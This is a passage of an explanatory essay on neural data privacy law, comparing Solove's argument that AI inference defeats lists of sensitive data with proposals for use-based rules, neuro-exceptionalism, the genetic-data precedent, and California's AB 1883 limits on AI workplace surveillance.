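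In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. He thinks definitions limited to the central nervous system are too narrow, and that even a wider one wouldn't protect the mind, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. Farahany's assessment of the workplace supports him. She told CalMatters that neural data doesn't yet reveal as much about workers as their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate do.

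In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), Solove extends the argument. Privacy notices describe the data that a company collects, but AI can infer things from that data that the notices don't disclose. Laws also give sensitive data the strongest protection, but AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. If a shopping history can reveal an illness, deciding which data to list as sensitive is almost impossible. Adding neural data to the list does not help solve that problem, and Solove sees no easy solution.

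Muñoz would base the rules on how people use neural data. His main concern is research. Definitions differ from state to state, so laboratories struggle to know what they may collect and share, and he argues that rules on use would protect people without halting research. A rule like Montana's, which requires consent for each recipient, would rule out open data unless it exempted research, because a laboratory that publishes recordings so that others can check its results can't name every future recipient. A rule on use could allow the laboratory to use those recordings to study sleep but forbid an insurer to use them to set prices.

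Rules on use also have weaknesses. A regulator can easily find out that a product contains EEG sensors, but has to inspect the company's servers to learn what the company does with the recordings. The company may already have years of data by the time a harmful use is discovered. Legislators would also have to list harmful uses in advance, even though decoders keep improving. And if Ienca is right that decoding someone's thoughts without permission is wrong even when nobody acts on the result, a law that applied only after a harmful use would not cover that wrong.

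Supporters of a separate legal category can answer part of Solove's criticism well. *Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* defends "neuro-exceptionalism", the view that brain data needs its own rules, as genetic data does. Its authors aren't convinced that a new human right is the way forward, but they also doubt that general privacy law is enough. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, emphasize how much consumer headsets can infer, including attention, emotion and sexual orientation. That list better describes what is possible in principle than what a headband can do reliably today. Still, a company knows before it sells a headset that the device will record brain activity, and it can't know everything that someone will later infer from the recordings. Collection is therefore a practical point at which to regulate, even if webcams need rules too.

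The genetic comparison also suggests that legislators can both define data by its source and restrict its uses. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 defines genetic information by its source and bans particular uses of it in employment and health insurance. Its gaps are in the uses it covers, since it doesn't stop life insurers from considering genetic tests.

California's AB 1883 combines the two approaches differently. It bans AI surveillance tools from collecting employees' neural data for any purpose and from inferring employees' emotions from any kind of data. An employer therefore can't replace the headset with a webcam to infer how staff feel about a union leaflet. None of the six states has a matching rule on use that protects people using an AI assistant at home. The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech* reports that Farahany is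 leading a Uniform Law Commission study committee on how US states should regulate mental privacy. The commission drafts model laws for states.
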